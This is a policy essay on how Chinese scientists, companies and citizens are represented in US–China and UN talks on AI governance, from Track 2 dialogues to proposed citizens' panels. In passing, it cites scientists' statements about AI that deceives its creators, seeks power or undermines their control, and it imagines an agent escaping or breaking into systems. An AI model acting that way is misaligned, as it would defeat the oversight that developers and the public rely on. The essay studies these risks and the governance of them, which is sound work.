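The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without telling governments what to do. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American opposition. No country may have more than two members. The two from China are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Beijing didn't appoint them, but it probably didn't object to either. Neither is among the Chinese scientists best known for warning about loss of control over AI.

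Two people can't represent a country's scientists, and the panel's rules don't require them to. The advantage is that outsiders know who Wang and Song are and can read what the panel publishes. If either signed a finding that embarrassed Beijing, that would be good evidence of independence.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a meeting for governments and what the UN calls "relevant stakeholders", meaning companies, academics and civil society groups. It ends with a summary by the two chairs, so no government has to accept a text it dislikes. This makes it easier both to admit critics and to ignore them.

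### The AI summits and WAICO

The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite, which has made China's place at the summits unsteady. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain invited a Chinese vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, as well as Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China signed the main declaration but was not part of the smaller group of governments that met companies on the second day and agreed on testing new models.

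At the Seoul summit in 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu made a commitment, but the Chinese government did not make a matching one. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led a higher-ranking delegation to Paris in February 2025, where China signed the declaration and the United States and Britain refused to. Both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. That summit coincided with Chinese New Year, which probably kept some Chinese companies and researchers at home.

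The summits have been the official forums most open to Chinese companies. Even there, the companies spoke mainly about their own plans, and none is known to have contradicted the Chinese government in its remarks.

China hosts WAICO, rather than attending as a guest. Quartz (2026) describes the 29-country organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 35 members. WAICO's founders are governments, many of which want training and computing power. Chinese companies could gain customers through it even without a formal role. Chinese experts might find it easier to attend than a foreign summit because they would not need permission to travel, but they would be speaking at an event hosted by their own government. WAICO is too new to have a record on admitting critics.

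### Who is allowed in

The talks between China and the United States have no rules of access. Each government brings whom it likes.

UN rules normally require a non-governmental organisation to have "consultative status" to attend meetings regularly, and China helps decide which organisations get it. Applications go first to a committee of 19 governments, on which China has long had a seat. Any member can delay a decision by asking the applicant another question, and a few members have kept some groups waiting for years this way. China's questions often concern how an applicant's website describes Taiwan or Tibet. The committee's parent body can overrule its decisions, as happened in 2016 after China and others voted to reject the Committee to Protect Journalists.

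Technology groups have been treated the same way elsewhere in the UN system. From 2020 China repeatedly blocked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, from becoming an observer at the UN's intellectual property agency. It objected partly to the foundation's link with a volunteer group in Taiwan. An AI safety organisation with a Taiwanese branch could face similar objections.

Some Chinese groups do have consultative status, but a 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that more than half of the roughly one hundred accredited groups it examined from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan had close ties to the Chinese government or the Party. A diplomat who meets a "Chinese civil society" speaker at a UN event therefore has reason to check who runs the group. The Geneva dialogue also took written submissions, so people without accreditation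 could give their views but could not reply.

Taiwan has no seat at the UN, which has recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative since 1971. UN guards have turned away visitors with Taiwanese passports. Taiwan also has no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing, as Feifei Hung points out in the DigiChina forum. Yet those talks may affect Taiwan's security, and its factories make most of the chips that advanced AI needs.

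APEC is the exception in including Taiwan, which can belong under the name Chinese Taipei because APEC's members are "economies" and not states. By custom, though, Taiwan's president stays away. In November Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's senior officials' meetings, said members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). If so, it is a rare official understanding on AI in a body that includes both Beijing and Taipei.

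### The forums compared

The table applies the four questions about representation to the Chinese participants in each forum.

| Forum | Who chose them? | Can they disagree with Beijing? | Do positions match opinion at home? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Ministries | No sign of it | Well on chips, poorly on extreme risks | Partly; leaders and ministries are known |
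| Leaders' meetings, 2024–26 | The Party leadership | No | Experts support human control; public unknown | Partly; short accounts and incomplete lists |
| SI Dialogue and incident channel | Apparently the trade negotiators | No sign of it | Unknown | Poorly |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General and General Assembly | In principle | Two members can't show this | Well |
| UN Global Dialogue | Ministries; other groups choose their own | Officials no; others at some risk | Experts mostly back the UN's role; public may not | Fairly well |
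| AI summits | Hosts, ministries and companies | Companies a little | Varies by summit | Partly |
| WAICO | The government | Unlikely | Many experts would rather use the UN | Too early to tell |

The UN panel ranks highest in the table but cannot commit any government, while the forums that can commit China rank lowest. This is partly unavoidable, because a government will only let people it controls make commitments on its behalf.

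American delegates to the bilateral talks would score about the same on the first two questions, but American politicians outside the federal government can openly take their own positions. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese outlet Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first. A Chinese provincial official would be very unlikely to tell an American outlet that Beijing might be slow and that their province could go first.

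### Should the talks stay small and closed?

Officials can speak more freely in small, private meetings. Admitting that a model escaped control helps prevent the next accident, but doing so publicly would frighten markets and embarrass the government. Testing methods are also sensitive, because knowing how to test a model for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan still thinks China and the United States could share fairly general information about testing, and he would focus on working-level technical meetings. He argues that Chinese labs, busy complying with compulsory rules, do much less voluntary testing for extreme risks than American labs, so better Chinese tests would make Americans safer too.

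Talks among a few countries can also be quick. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a direct line between their capitals in June 1963 and had it working by August. An AI incident channel, like that line, doesn't need a hundred other countries to take part. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

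Secrecy let the delegates in Geneva speak frankly, but the meeting was still unproductive. They had little to say to each other because the people interested in extreme risks were mostly on one side. Singer, who favours narrow talks, partly accepts this point and wants the American government to work closely with AI developers while allowing for their commercial interests, an approach that would also suit China.

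Closed talks are also easy to drop. When the US government lost interest in 2025, few people outside the two governments had a stake in the dialogue or knew enough about it to complain. A promise made by trade officials may also mean little to the regulators and companies that have to carry it out, particularly if they learn of it from a one-sentence news report.

The strongest objection is that the people who bear the risk may not be represented. Deciding what counts as a "serious" incident is partly technical, but it also means deciding which harms matter. Officials on both sides might readily agree to report an attack on a power grid but leave out a police system that wrongly flags thousands of people, because nobody at the table would have much reason to raise it.

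A small group seems better for an incident line, provided it includes people who understand the models and can reach the companies quickly. The case for a small group is much weaker for decisions about acceptable risk. Even the incident line doesn't need as much secrecy as it has now, because the two governments could publish who staffs it and what it covers without revealing any incidents.

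## What unofficial dialogues add

Many of the scientists and policy scholars missing from the official talks meet foreigners in unofficial ones. Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk. These meetings let Chinese experts publicly endorse ideas that their diplomats have never proposed, though most of them belong to a small circle in Beijing and Shanghai.

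### How a Track 2 meeting works

An institution on each side usually hosts the dialogue, and a foundation pays for it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The idea came from a conference at Tsinghua that July, according to the Chinese account in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a joint event. Brookings approached Fu Ying, who heads CISS. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest founded, have paid for the meetings.

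The organisers say little in public about how they choose the Chinese participants. The Chinese host probably draws up the list, since it knows who can come and whom officials will listen to. University staff in China generally need their employer's permission to go abroad, and some company researchers now need the government's. So participants have usually passed at least one check, though nobody has appointed them to speak for China.

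Many Track 2 meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Some are more secretive. Before a closed meeting in Thailand in May 2024, two American participants told DefenseScoop (2024) about their plans but asked it not to publish until the meeting was over, to "protect the process". Confidentiality protects Chinese experts who depart from the official line, but it also means that outsiders mostly see what both sides agreed to publish, which is likely to be the least controversial part.

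The results reach governments mainly through the participants. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden. R. David Edelman, another American participant and former official, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and rely on outsiders to work out ideas. Governments can then adopt an idea or walk away with "total deniability". This deniability makes the dialogues' influence very hard to prove.

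### The main dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists who worry about extreme risks. Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped convene the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series. Each meeting has produced a joint statement, according to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* also includes the first statement.

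| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | States should treat AI safety as a "global public good", prepare jointly for emergencies and fund ways to verify safety claims |
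| Shanghai, July 2025 | Governments should require safety tests and agree on red lines, with an international body to coordinate verification |

In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but don't name the officials or mention any promise from them.

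The exchange between Brookings and Tsinghua is narrower and deals mostly with military AI. It had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Early on, the teams found that they used the same words differently, so they compiled a glossary, starting with six terms that included "autonomous weapons systems". They compared each government's published definitions instead of negotiating shared ones. The glossary is a modest step, but a rule about autonomous weapons would mean little if each side had different weapons in mind. CISS has also held four meetings with European experts, according to its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

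Concordia AI holds forums in China and sends staff abroad. Its July 2026 forum in Shanghai included Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. In October its staff visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical employees on China's approach to AI safety. The trip also included meetings with technology companies in New York and Washington. Maxwell (2026) relays Politico's report of the trip in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

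Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow AI development if the United States did. Concordia AI can tell them what Chinese scholars have written on this, but it can't answer for the government. It discussed a coordinated slowdown only weeks after Chinese state media had been attacking American slowdown proposals, which suggests some independence.

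### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association is harder to classify because no ministry publicly runs it, though its leaders say it has government support. It debuted alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

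The fullest study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), drew on dozens of interviews and found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it didn't test models, and it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

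Singer and colleagues consider the association's launch itself a victory for the experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and they think a speech by Xi suggests that these experts may be influencing the leadership. But they found that the association had not yet turned its foreign contacts into domestic policy, such as rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. They suspect that the government backed it mostly to gain a place in global discussions. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues himself, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He therefore has some stake in the question, which makes the paper's caution about the association's influence more persuasive.

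They proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of the association's influence at home. The result was mixed, because the action plan released there dealt with emergency response but named no government body to carry it out. Xi's warning a year later about loss of control is more encouraging, though it also has explanations that don't involve the association.

### Tracing one idea: human control of nuclear weapons

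The principle that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an idea that moved from an unofficial meeting to an official text. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams had reached a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision. Biden and Xi said much the same in Lima seven months later.

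Participants have described the connection between the dialogue and the two presidents' decision in different ways. In January 2025 Kahl said the teams were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the teams had agreed on, but he didn't quite claim that the dialogue led to the endorsement. Brookings' later essay *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* said the dialogue had laid the groundwork for the decision. Forrest gave much of the credit to the glossary, but the teams had reached their understanding on nuclear weapons months before they published it in August 2024.

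The dates and similar wording show that the idea was in the dialogue before the leaders adopted it, but not that a negotiator took it from there. The United States didn't need to, because it had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop". Kimmel also recalls that the two governments worked on nuclear command and control themselves in 2024.

If the dialogue contributed anything, it was therefore probably on the Chinese side. It would have let people with contacts in Beijing learn, before any official had to take a position, that the principle was acceptable to Americans and required little of China. This is plausible given who runs CISS, but only a draft or a Chinese negotiator's account could confirm it.

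But four and a half years of unofficial talks evidently hadn't given the officials a common agenda. The April article suggested one for the coming official talks, including attacks on infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. Ryan Hass, who helps lead the Brookings side, later called the official meeting in Geneva that May "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

Experts at a Beijing laboratory also quoted the scientists' statement from the Venice meeting in a commentary on TC260's first safety framework, published in a journal that a state cybersecurity body oversees. The statement had clearly reached people who help interpret official policy, but it probably hadn't affected the framework, which came out in the same month as the meeting. TC260 had also warned developers about deception and self-replication a month before the scientists' meeting that produced the Beijing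 red lines.

Similar language about early warning in unofficial dialogues and Chinese policy can suggest influence where there may be none. Participants at the Venice meeting discussed early warning thresholds, and the association called for them in its launch document in Paris. The two events are linked through Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. In April 2025 the Politburo called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". But Chinese disaster planners have long used this vocabulary for floods and epidemics, and AI had already been added to the national emergency plan's list of risks in February.

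### Who signs the statements

IDAIS publishes the names of everyone who signs its statements, so it is possible to count the participants from China. The table sorts people by main employer. It lists Fu Ying under Tsinghua, where her centre is, and counts people with posts in both cities under Beijing.

| | Beijing, March 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 24 | 32 |
| Based in China | 13 | 15 |
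| Tsinghua University | 4 | 6 |
| Other universities and laboratories | 5 | 4 |
| Companies and investors | 4 | 2 |
| CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank | 0 | 2 |
| Concordia AI | 0 | 1 |
| Cities | Beijing 13 | Beijing 10, Shanghai 5 |

Five people signed both times, so the 28 Chinese signatures came from 23 people. Seven on each list are computer scientists at universities or laboratories. Most of the others work on policy or run companies.

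Nobody on either list comes from Shenzhen or Hangzhou, where Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. Neither list includes a trade unionist, a journalist, a serving officer or anyone who speaks for the workers or consumers whom AI affects. The lists don't record everyone who attended. Zhou Bowen took part in the Shanghai meeting but didn't sign, although two researchers from his laboratory did. He may have disagreed with the text, or he may have avoided signing because he heads a state-backed institution.

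Other dialogues draw on the same circle. All three Chinese speakers at the January 2025 Brookings event held posts at CISS, and the eight founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association are all in Beijing or Shanghai. Chinese companies have been harder to attract. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, but ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, according to DailyAI, citing the Financial Times. A scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 drew a slightly wider group, including someone from Huawei and a scholar from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

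The foreign participants are hardly representative of their countries either. Most who signed in Shanghai work at North American or British universities or at organisations devoted to AI safety. The meetings therefore bring together two groups of specialists who already agree on much, which makes a joint statement easier to write but less informative about the participants' countries.

### Obstacles outside China

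American law makes some of these contacts risky. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had three people on the 2024 list, is now on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. The listing doesn't forbid conversation or the exchange of published research. But an American may need a licence to share unpublished technical methods or software, and a cautious university lawyer may advise against meeting at all. This affects safety testing most, because the useful details are often unpublished. Singer and colleagues also point to proposed American laws against joint AI research with China. Singapore has nevertheless worked with the academy on finding weaknesses in AI systems.

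Visas are another obstacle, though there seems to be no public count of refusals for AI dialogues. In 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. That order covers student and exchange visas, so someone coming for a three-day conference could still apply for a business visa, but might be refused. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams reduce the problem by meeting in third countries.

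Political hostility on one side also makes contact harder on the other. In July 2026 Chinese technology firms declined to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress. Razdan (2026) notes in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that the visit came while the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. Observers saw the refusal as a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. A company facing that accusation would also have had reasons to avoid people who advise American legislators.

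### Do participants just repeat the official line?

Some Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues repeat official positions, at least in some settings. The document that the China AI Safety and Development Association presented in Paris makes the United Nations the central platform for governance, as Beijing does. In April 2026, 16 Chinese organisations issued an initiative calling for "open, fair, inclusive, and effective" global governance, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. A foreign reader could easily mistake the initiative for a foreign ministry text. Fu Ying used an article about the association's launch to defend open-source models against Bengio's warnings. Her defence suited Chinese developers, but her point that openness helps people find flaws is reasonable.

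The IDAIS statements are much harder to dismiss this way. In 2024 the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu backed a ban on developing AI that can improve itself autonomously. None of China's main official texts contains such a ban. In 2025 two CAICT officials signed a statement that some systems already show a "propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Four months later, their institute ranked loss of control fairly low.

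However, all these departures concern the dangers of advanced AI, a subject on which the Party press also allows alarm. The main proposals in the four statements do not address censorship or police surveillance. Chinese participants would take a far greater risk by signing a text on those subjects, and organisers who proposed one would probably lose their access to Chinese officials.

Defenders of the dialogues reply that this access is what makes the participants useful. Xue advises the State Council, and Fu knows how the foreign ministry works, so an idea they accept has some chance of being heard. A dissident in exile could speak more freely but could not take a proposal back to Beijing. This is a good reason to use people like Xue and Fu to test what China might agree to, but they are a poor sample of Chinese opinion because the qualities that give them access also make them unusual.

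The meetings may also give too hopeful a picture of what governments would accept. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The poll can't show which group is right, because it had only 13 respondents, found mostly through Kimmel's own contacts. The former officials may be less hopeful because they spent years watching talks with China fail, whereas people who volunteer for unofficial dialogues presumably believe that talks can work.

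## Ways to bring more Chinese voices into negotiations

Proposals for bringing more Chinese people into the talks range from a delegation with a few added engineers to a group of citizens chosen by lottery. Four criteria help to compare them: whether participants stay safe, whether participants can depart from the government's position, how many kinds of people are included, and whether anyone present can make commitments for the Chinese state. No proposal meets all four, mainly because the officials who can make those commitments are the people least free to depart from the government's position.

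### Scientists and engineers in the delegations

The easiest change would be to add scientists and company engineers to the existing government talks. The two governments would set up a working group, each name a handful of members, and publish the list. They would then give the group one narrow question, such as how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, want talks between government technical experts and cite a Cold War precedent, in which American and Soviet specialists worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. Rivals can evidently share technical methods without trusting each other, though counting missiles is much easier than measuring a model's abilities.

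China has also let outsiders advise it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–10 September 2021* (2021) describes a standing council on environment and development, where experts from governments, universities, business and civil society recommend policies to China. The environment is less sensitive than frontier AI, and the council doesn't negotiate.

The costs would be small, mostly for travel, interpreters and experts' time, but the participants would have little independence. A ministry would choose the Chinese members, and an engineer whose employer needs official approval for its products is unlikely to contradict that ministry in front of Americans. An open call for candidates would help somewhat. The UN chose its scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific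 Panel*.

Kimmel suggests that governments also invite public comments before the talks, as Washington did for a planned US-China Board of Trade after the May 2026 summit. This would cost almost nothing and could reach people no ministry would pick. Chinese regulators already take comments on draft rules, but there is no sign that Beijing has asked the public what it should seek from the United States.

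The plan fails if the engineers sit behind the diplomats and say nothing. It also does little for anyone outside the industry, which is gaining access to leaders without it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France invited AI executives to a working lunch with G7 leaders in June. A new commission linked to the UN's telecommunications agency includes executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic alongside heads of state.

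### A direct line between companies

Thorbecke argues that companies and researchers should exchange safety information directly, because regulators may lack the technical knowledge and the new government channel only operates after something has gone wrong. The channel also depends on the other side answering. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a military crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call.

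To set up a direct line for reporting incidents between Chinese and American AI companies, a few developers would agree on a short form covering what the model did, what it gained access to and what stopped it. Each company would name someone to answer at any hour. Lawyers in both countries would clear in advance the categories of information the companies could share, and the companies would run a drill. Both governments should receive copies of the completed forms, since a private line would otherwise look suspicious to them.

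A new network at WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, offers a partial model. Technical experts from companies, universities and civil society can apply to join through a public form, and must keep to technical issues and avoid policy advocacy. But the network is for discussion, so it doesn't show that competitors would report their own failures to each other.

The main costs are lawyers and staff on call. The law may also prevent companies from sharing the most useful details. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid sharing information about undisclosed software flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, and American export controls restrict some technical exchanges. A company might therefore be able to report that an agent had escaped but not which flaw it used.

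Companies may also stay silent to avoid alarming customers or regulators. Even a line that worked well would add only the companies' knowledge to the talks, not what other people in China want.

### Surveys made for the talks

Existing polls cover AI in general, but negotiators need answers to narrower questions, such as whether a company should have to warn a foreign government when its AI agent breaks into a system in that country. A Chinese and a foreign university could write the questions together, publish them before collecting answers, and ask Americans the same questions. Interviewers would have to visit or telephone people who don't use online panels, and a list experiment could cover the more sensitive questions.

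The seven-country experiment shows that researchers can still ask people in China who should write AI rules. A survey with a useful list experiment would need a larger sample, and home visits cost far more than online questionnaires.

Surveys commissioned from abroad are hard to keep independent of the Chinese government. Chinese rules from 2004 require surveys for foreign clients to go through a licensed agency, and social surveys also need official approval. Officials could therefore remove the most important questions. Researchers could at least agree beforehand to publish a list of any questions officials remove, though officials might then refuse approval.

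Large international consultations on AI don't yet make up for the lack of Chinese voices in negotiations. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants across more than 70 countries. But Prolific, which recruits the participants, says it set quotas by region because it had limited access to some countries. Where people were hard to find, anyone in the region could join on a first-come basis, so a regional quota could be filled without anyone from mainland China. There seems to be no public record of a citizens' assembly on AI with members drawn by lot in mainland China.

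### What happened in Zeguo

However, Chinese officials have let randomly chosen citizens decide how to spend public money. The best-documented case is Zeguo, a manufacturing township in Zhejiang province. In 2005 it held a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer the same questions before and after studying and discussing the subject.

According to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*, the experiment was held in Zeguo because the town's Party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, volunteered for it at a workshop. Fishkin, He and colleagues (2010), who helped to design the experiment, report in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* that officials had about 40 million yuan to spend and 30 possible building projects that would cost 137 million yuan in total. The officials promised to fund the projects that participants rated highest.

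The organisers drew 275 names from a household registration list. Of these, 269 people answered the first questionnaire, 257 came on the day and 235 completed the final one. Each attendee received 50 yuan (then about $6), or less than 13,000 yuan in total. Local teachers led 16 small groups, which prepared questions for panels of experts. The final questionnaires were confidential.

Over the day, support for sewage treatment rose and support for several roads that served particular villages fell. Jiang had not expected residents to care so much about sewage. The participants did not simply move towards the initial views of men, business owners or the better educated. The local legislature approved the results, and the township built all 12 of the top-rated projects.

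The sample seriously underrepresented women and, probably, migrants. About two-thirds of the participants were men because households could choose who took part, a fault that later polls corrected. The registration list probably missed most of Zeguo's roughly 120,000 migrants, who were about as numerous as its permanent residents.

Officials held another poll on building projects in 2006 and one on the township's whole budget in 2008. Of the 97 deputies in the local legislature, 75 watched the 2008 poll, and they adjusted the budget when they met a week later. The polls covered only local spending, so nobody asked Zeguo's residents whether the police should use facial recognition. The residents also chose from a list that officials had written.

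### The Global Assembly's Chinese members

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change is the closest precedent for an international panel with Chinese members. Its organisers picked 100 places around the world by lottery, weighted by population, and 18 of them were in China. Local organisations recruited four to six people near each place, for a pool of 675. The organisers then used a second lottery to choose one person per place, so that the final 100 matched the world's population by sex, age, education and attitude to climate change.

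According to its process plans, the Global Assembly had 98 members, who met online for 68 hours each over 12 weeks, or about 6,700 hours in total, with a support team of more than 50. A newer assembly on climate and food planned 42 hours for 105 members in early 2026, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

*Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that a worker from China was among the members who read out the assembly's declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. This carried little political risk because the declaration asked governments to keep a promise they had already made in Paris. Reading out a declaration that criticised China's use of AI would be much riskier for a Chinese member.

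*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that the lottery was less random than planned. The rules called for at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and members, but some members were their recruiters' friends or former colleagues. Recruiters in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event. Covid restrictions also kept many of them from knocking on doors.

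The members came from very different backgrounds but expressed a fairly narrow range of opinions. Nobody argued that climate change wasn't real, although about a third had said during recruitment that it was not a global crisis. Radical criticism of capitalism was also absent, and Curato and colleagues suggest that the choice of expert evidence may be part of the reason. If a panel on AI were held in China, the people who wrote its briefing papers could have more influence than those who ran the lottery to select its members.

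### Drawing a 100-seat Chinese panel

Suppose organisers want 100 people aged 15 or over who match China's 2020 census on residence, age and schooling. The first column of numbers below shows the census shares rounded to whole seats. The second shows how the same seats would be filled by an online survey, using the Chinese sample from the seven-country experiment for schooling.

| Group | Seats by census | Seats if filled like an online survey |
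|---|---|---|
| Urban residents | 64 | Probably more |
| Rural residents | 36 | Probably fewer |
| Aged 15–34 | 31 | Probably more |
| Aged 35–59 | 46 | Unclear |
| Aged 60 or over | 23 | Probably fewer |
| College or university | 19 | 46 |
| No college or university | 81 | 54 |

Twenty-seven people without higher education would lose their seats to people with it. The comparison is slightly rough because the survey counted people who expected to get a degree, while the census counted short college courses. The share of graduates has also risen since 2020. Neither comes close to explaining the gap.

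To fill the seats, organisers could pick 25 counties and city districts at random, giving larger ones a better chance, and invite several hundred people in each. They would then draw four people per place from those who accepted and check the totals against the table. They would also need to check combinations of traits, because a panel could have exactly 36 rural members and 19 graduates and still include no older farmers who left school at 12.

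Organizers should recruit people where they live instead of where they are registered. The census counted about 376 million people, more than a quarter of the population, living away from their registered homes. A lottery based on local registers would miss many of them, as Zeguo's probably did.

Even with a perfect draw, a vote by 100 members has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a result of 58 to 42 could easily be chance. Small groups may also be left out. Uyghurs make up about 0.8% of the population, so a purely random panel of this size has a 43% chance of including none. Organisers could reserve seats for them, but a Uyghur member would be easy to identify, which could put them at risk when discussing police use of AI, the subject on which their evidence matters most. It would be safer to collect that evidence another way and give the panel subjects on which people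 in China can already disagree in public, such as AI at work or chatbots for children.

If the panel followed the Global Assembly's schedule, its members would spend a total of 6,800 hours on it. Paying them an assumed 50 yuan an hour would cost 340,000 yuan, before staff, travel, childcare and interpreters. The panel would also need someone to receive its results. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes "docking points", places in the UN talks and AI summits where officials would have to consider what such panels recommend. The obvious candidates are the second UN dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the AI summit in Geneva that year.

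Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* lists Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu among the supporters of a permanent global citizens' assembly, but Beijing is not publicly known to have backed it. Part of the Swiss foreign ministry helped to organise a planning workshop in March 2026. Organisers could also start smaller, using one of five designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), in which local partners hold separate dialogues following a common plan and combine the results. A Chinese university could then run the Chinese part.

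### Seats for workers and civil society

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 was open to more kinds of people than any other official forum. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations. But attending gave participants limited influence. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions, says groups outside government had few chances to engage directly with governments. It asks the UN to help participants get visas, confirm speakers properly and make room for workers and marginalised groups.

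Adding seats would not necessarily bring in ordinary people. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports that participants at the March planning workshop worried that such formats mostly empower those with money and specialist knowledge. Beijing can also obstruct UN accreditation for Chinese groups.

WAICO is harder to open because its members are states. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was talking about countries, and at least five more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

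Other intergovernmental bodies make room for non-governmental members. The 2022 coffee agreement will let companies and civil society groups apply for affiliate membership once it takes effect, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Comparative analysis* (2024). WAICO could create a similar class of affiliates, publish the applications, explain every refusal and pay for poorer groups to travel. This would add little to the cost of the headquarters and secretariat it already has to build.

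The International Labour Organization goes much further, because each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to its annual conference, and each delegate votes separately. But China's worker delegate comes from the Party-led union federation. If WAICO reserved a seat for Chinese workers, it would probably also go to a delegate from the federation. Such a delegate could still raise layoffs caused by AI, since the unions' newspaper has done so, but would be a poor choice to speak for workers who want to organise independently.

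### Evidence from people who cannot speak openly

Some people should not attend negotiations because doing so would endanger them or their families. An organization independent of the negotiating governments, such as a university or a UN human rights office, could collect their evidence and pass on only a summary to negotiators. This would work for people in China who can communicate safely, and for Chinese people abroad who plan to return or have relatives in China.

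The collectors would need to take several precautions:

1. Agree with each person on the exact wording to publish, and let them withdraw it until then.
2. Store names separately from the evidence, or don't record them.
3. Report only on groups large enough to hide in. "An engineer at a Hangzhou laboratory who writes kernels" may describe very few people.
4. Check claims against documents or other witnesses, so that negotiators don't have to rely on an anonymous story.
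5. Decide beforehand what help to offer if a name leaks.

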